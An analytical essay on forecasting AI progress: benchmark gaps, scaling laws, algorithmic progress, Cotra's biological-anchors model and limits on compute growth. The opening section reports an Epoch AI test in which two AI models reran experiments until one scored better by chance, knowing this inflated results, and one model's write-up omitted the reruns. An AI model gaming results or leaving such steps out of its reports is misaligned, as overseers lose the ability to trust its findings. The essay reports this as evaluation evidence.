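*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. It compared their results with those of a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own mistakes. Fable 5 failed to improve on the starting point. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its approach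 made training much slower. After allowing for the extra time and leaving out gains from breaking the rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, even though they had identified in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training but still didn't match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

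This is strong evidence against inferring research ability from a benchmark score, but weaker evidence about how far AI is from doing research. It covers only one problem, and the comparison is with a published success, while many of human researchers' ideas also use 3,000 chip-hours and fail. A fairer comparison would give the same task and budget to several human teams who also hadn't read the paper.

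The same gap appears in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which came with some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics, and most benchmark tasks are of this kind. Benchmark scores may therefore rise faster than the abilities they are supposed to measure.

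Estimates of how far benchmark results run ahead of real work are in dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers on self-contained tasks, many of which an employee who knows the code would finish sooner. Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete as written.

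If the ratio stayed at 33, forecasters could correct for it. Thirty-three times is about five doublings, so at the current pace real work would trail the benchmark by 18 months, and a forecaster could add that delay to the benchmark date. But Naam finds that the ratio grew between June and October 2026. If it keeps growing, the delay will grow too, and forecasters can't use the benchmark trend to date the real ability. This evidence is limited to five months of data from one company, and such data seem to me the most useful thing for the laboratories to keep publishing.

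### What the milestone is called

People who agree about the technology can still give dates decades apart when the question is worded differently. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, they gave 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the second milestone should not come 69 years after the first.

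OpenAI set itself a much nearer goal, an AI "research intern" by September 2026. Gear Live (2026) quotes the definition, which covers well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that OpenAI itself wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. A system can meet this standard with a lot of human help. Fortune (2026) reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

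In a survey published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a far more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring every occupation, because a single one can delay the date however quickly AI masters the others.

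The question also told people to assume that the milestone comes this century, which makes the dates earlier. An expert who thinks there is an 80% chance of that, and who answers 2050, is giving a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it happens by 2050. A newspaper that reports "experts expect this by 2050" leaves out the assumption, so readers may think the expert gave a 50% chance.

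## Computing power as a predictor of AI capability

A benchmark trend records results without showing what drives them. Some forecasters start instead from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Spending and chip prices determine how much compute a company can afford. More compute lowers the model's prediction error, and lower error raises its test scores. Forecasters take a high enough score to mean that the model has reached a capability milestone. The forecast can fail at any of these steps.

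### From money to compute

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. Most of the growth came from higher spending. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI gives a similar growth rate for training compute since 2010, 4.4-fold a year.

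Even if computing power grows steadily, uncertainty about the growth rate produces a wide range of forecasts after a few years. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fourfold to sixfold a year, which would multiply it by about 1,000 to 7,800 over five years. An earlier OpenAI study, *AI and Compute*, extrapolated a faster trend, but Epoch AI found evidence that this trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published the study.

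### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues described how loss falls as models grow:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra error from limited model size and limited data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

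The table uses the round, illustrative values *E* = 1.7, *A* = *B* = 400 and α = β = 0.3. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.82 | 6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.26 | 10% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.98 | 14% |

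With these values, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above *E*. Making the first model ten times larger without adding data would lower its loss only to 2.42.

This is the best-established step, but it too has failed outside the range of the original data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded from small models that developers should put most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) calculate that the two methods are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but that their efficiency diverges at larger sizes. By 2023, using Hoffmann's method was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

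### From prediction error to test scores

Owen (2024) is an early study of whether compute predicts benchmark scores. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), it found that scores tend to follow an S-curve as compute grows and are especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the curve.

Later studies disagree about how reliable the relationship is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 (39%). On others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated or got worse as loss fell. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

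Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by leaving out loss and predicting accuracy *Q* directly from compute *C*:

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, the predicted score is 65% with ten times the compute and 76% with a hundred times. The team fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems.

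The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested predictability differently. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation turned its trend into a straight line, so a sudden S-shaped rise counted against it. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, which excludes the flat early stretch where forecasting is hardest. Their method could not have been used on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when every model scored under 1%.

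Averaging may also discard useful information. Two models can have the same average loss but be good at predicting different tokens, and only some of those tokens matter for a given test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the losses on individual tokens. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than the usual S-curve did.

These tests cover short horizons. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes about 14 months. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of how often models solve problems were useful only if the largest model in the fit had at least a hundredth of the target's compute, a gap of just under three years at that rate. OpenAI predicted across a larger gap, using models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its average performance on a set of programming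 problems. But all these researchers were predicting models trained much like the ones in their data, whereas an outside forecaster also has to allow for changes in training methods.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how much such changes matter. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of finished models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising, meaning that the best new models outscored the best older ones with the same compute.

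The four stable results are weaker evidence than they seem, because even a boundary set far too high would have 100% of models below it, which is within two points of 98%. A baseline that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the compute-based curve. On a stricter measure, using compute reduced the error by about a fifth. The researchers also tested only amounts of compute covered by the earlier models, so they checked whether the relationship lasts but left untested whether it extends to larger models.

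The final step, from scores to milestones, has been tested the least. Ho and colleagues could predict METR's time horizons from their combined benchmark scale with an R² of 0.85, but this only links one set of test results to another. Epoch AI's experiment with inventing a training method showed that a model can have excellent scores and still be poor at research.

### Algorithmic progress

Researchers also find ways to get the same result with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Forecasters often combine it with compute. Open Philanthropy defines "effective compute" as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

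Compute can be counted, but algorithmic progress has to be inferred, and different methods give very different rates.

| Method | Result | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain newer image classifiers to match a 2012 result | 44 times less compute by 2019 | 1.7 times |
| Fit a statistical model to hundreds of published language models | 22,000 times less, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Compare models on a combined benchmark scale | None given for the whole period | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
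| Remove improvements from a modern model, then extrapolate | 3,360 times less, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |

The estimate of sixfold a year comes from Ho and colleagues, who assume that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability on their scale, *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. They first estimate *k* from models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. They then attribute to algorithms whatever improvement in leading models compute can't explain. This leftover gain was 0.297 a year, and *k* was 0.168, so algorithms did the work of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much compute. The answer is very sensitive to *k*, which the team could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone implies a gain of fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies twentyfold.

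Gundlach and colleagues dispute the 22,000-fold estimate. They removed the improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Multiplying the gains from individual improvements gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all of them together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

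Their explanation is that some improvements help more in larger models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the target loss got harder to reach. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimate that switching to transformers was equivalent to using 352 times as much compute. This brings their total to 3,360, within a factor of seven of the disputed figure. But their largest models had 29 million parameters, so their figure depends on a much longer extrapolation than the ones that worked for test scores.

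If they are right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a current design appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but only because developers keep building larger models. The same design's advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three well-known estimates that the required compute halves every six to eight months. Because these estimates measure different things, their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. One is Epoch AI's estimate for training, another is based on the falling price of using open models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

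### Compute used after pre-training

The scaling law describes pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason at length before they reply. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, but made each answer much more expensive.

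A forecaster who tracked only pre-training would have missed the gains from reasoning models. Ho and colleagues show that extending the capability trend from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, would have underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that later set a record on their capability scale was a reasoning model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pre-trained model, which suggests that OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning.

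Reasoning models may not explain the whole acceleration, because Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before the first of these models appeared. The date is uncertain, because the method Ho and colleagues use to detect accelerations also detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

A model's score also depends on how much computing it uses when it runs. If a model solves a programming problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one correct answer 89% of the time. Krajewski and colleagues found that additional attempts help more when the model was trained with more compute. A forecast therefore has to specify how much computing the model may use on each question and whether there is a way to identify a correct answer among its attempts.

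### The biological-anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The report estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

For the first part, Cotra used biological comparisons, which she called anchors. They range from the computation a human brain performs by age 32, with a median of about 10²⁸ operations after adjustments, to all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to three anchors in between, based on training a neural network as powerful as the brain. These three differ in how long the system must work on a task before it learns whether it did well, and the middle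 one requires about 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Under the model, the chance of enough affordable compute was 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050, and Cotra chose 2050 as her median date for transformative AI.

That date can't be scored yet, but the inputs can.

| Input | Cotra's value | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Growth in spending per run after 2025 | 1.4 times a year | 3.5 times a year |
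| Growth in computing per dollar | 1.3 times a year | 1.5 times a year |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times a year | About 3 times a year |

Cotra's figure for 2025 was remarkably good, given that it was more than a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020. But she calculated it from a price and a budget, so errors in the two could have cancelled out. The spending comparison is less conclusive, because she expected rapid growth until 2025 and a slowdown afterwards, and the later estimate is based mostly on years before 2025.

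Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to algorithmic progress. A simplified version of her model supports this. It starts from 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 and calculates when effective compute reaches the middle anchor. Like Cotra's model, it caps spending on one training run at 1% of US GDP, initially about $250 billion.

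| Inputs | Date |
|---|---|
| All of Cotra's | 2047 |
| Algorithmic progress of 1.7 times a year | 2041 |
| Algorithmic progress of 2.1 times a year | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3 times a year | 2036 |
| Later estimates of spending and chip prices only | 2043 |
| All the later estimates | 2033 |

Correcting algorithmic progress moves the date by 11 years, while correcting spending and prices moves it by only four, because spending that grows faster soon reaches the limit. If algorithms also improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, the last date becomes about 2030.

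Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was the study of image classifiers, which implies progress of 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to about 1.3 because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a narrow test that researchers could optimise directly. That adjustment alone accounts for six of the 11 years. She also wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The "later estimate" of threefold a year is disputed, so this part of the audit compares one estimate with another.

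The report also used single values instead of ranges for its trends in prices and efficiency. As Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out, this made the forecast overconfident. A range that included threefold algorithmic progress would have given early dates a much higher probability.

Other forecasters did not clearly do better than Cotra. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. Some of the tournament's forecasts were already wrong by 2023, although participants made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In 2026, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts of AI's software skills she had made that January already looked much too conservative.

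None of this tests the anchors. More accurate inputs improve the estimate of when 3 × 10³⁴ operations will be reached, but nobody knows whether that much compute would produce transformative AI or whether far less would be enough.

### Compute, time and Wright's law

Forecasts based on compute have the same weakness as those based on Wright's law. Compute, like cumulative production, rose steadily over time, so it is hard to separate its effects in past data from those of anything else that improved in the same years. Ho and colleagues tried to separate compute from algorithms by comparing models of different sizes from the same generation. This helps isolate the effect of compute on capability but leaves open what drives algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of that progress may come from growing compute instead of a steady flow of new ideas.

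Whether algorithmic gains depend on growth in compute would matter if that growth slowed. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 0.27 a year and better algorithms add 0.30. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, overall progress would slow by 20%. It would slow by 43% if algorithmic gains depended entirely on the growth of compute. As with solar panels, the best test of this dependence would be a change in the growth of the input.

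### What could bend the trend

Compute growth may well slow soon. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the share of new chips that each one needs will double every year. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing power, but only for a few more years. After that, the industry would have to build faster to sustain their growth, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

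Epoch AI estimates that training runs have also become longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that leading models should reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold, unless developers used more chips at once.

Power and construction are slower to change but easier to foresee. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so forecasters can already see many of the sites that will be running in 2028. The largest known site has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects to have one equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year, though a company can spread one training run over several sites. In a study for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI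 concluded that limits on power, data and chips could probably be overcome until 2030.

AI systems that do AI research could have the opposite effect by speeding up algorithmic progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson added this possibility to Cotra's model, moving the model's median date from 2053 to 2043. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take if AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, raising the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold.

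| | Compute grows 5-fold a year | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |
| Algorithms improve 9-fold a year | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |

On these figures, research at double speed would more than make up for compute growing half as fast. But research speed may itself depend on compute. If the most valuable ideas show their advantage only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, AI researchers would need a great deal of compute to find them, and a shortage of chips would slow their work.
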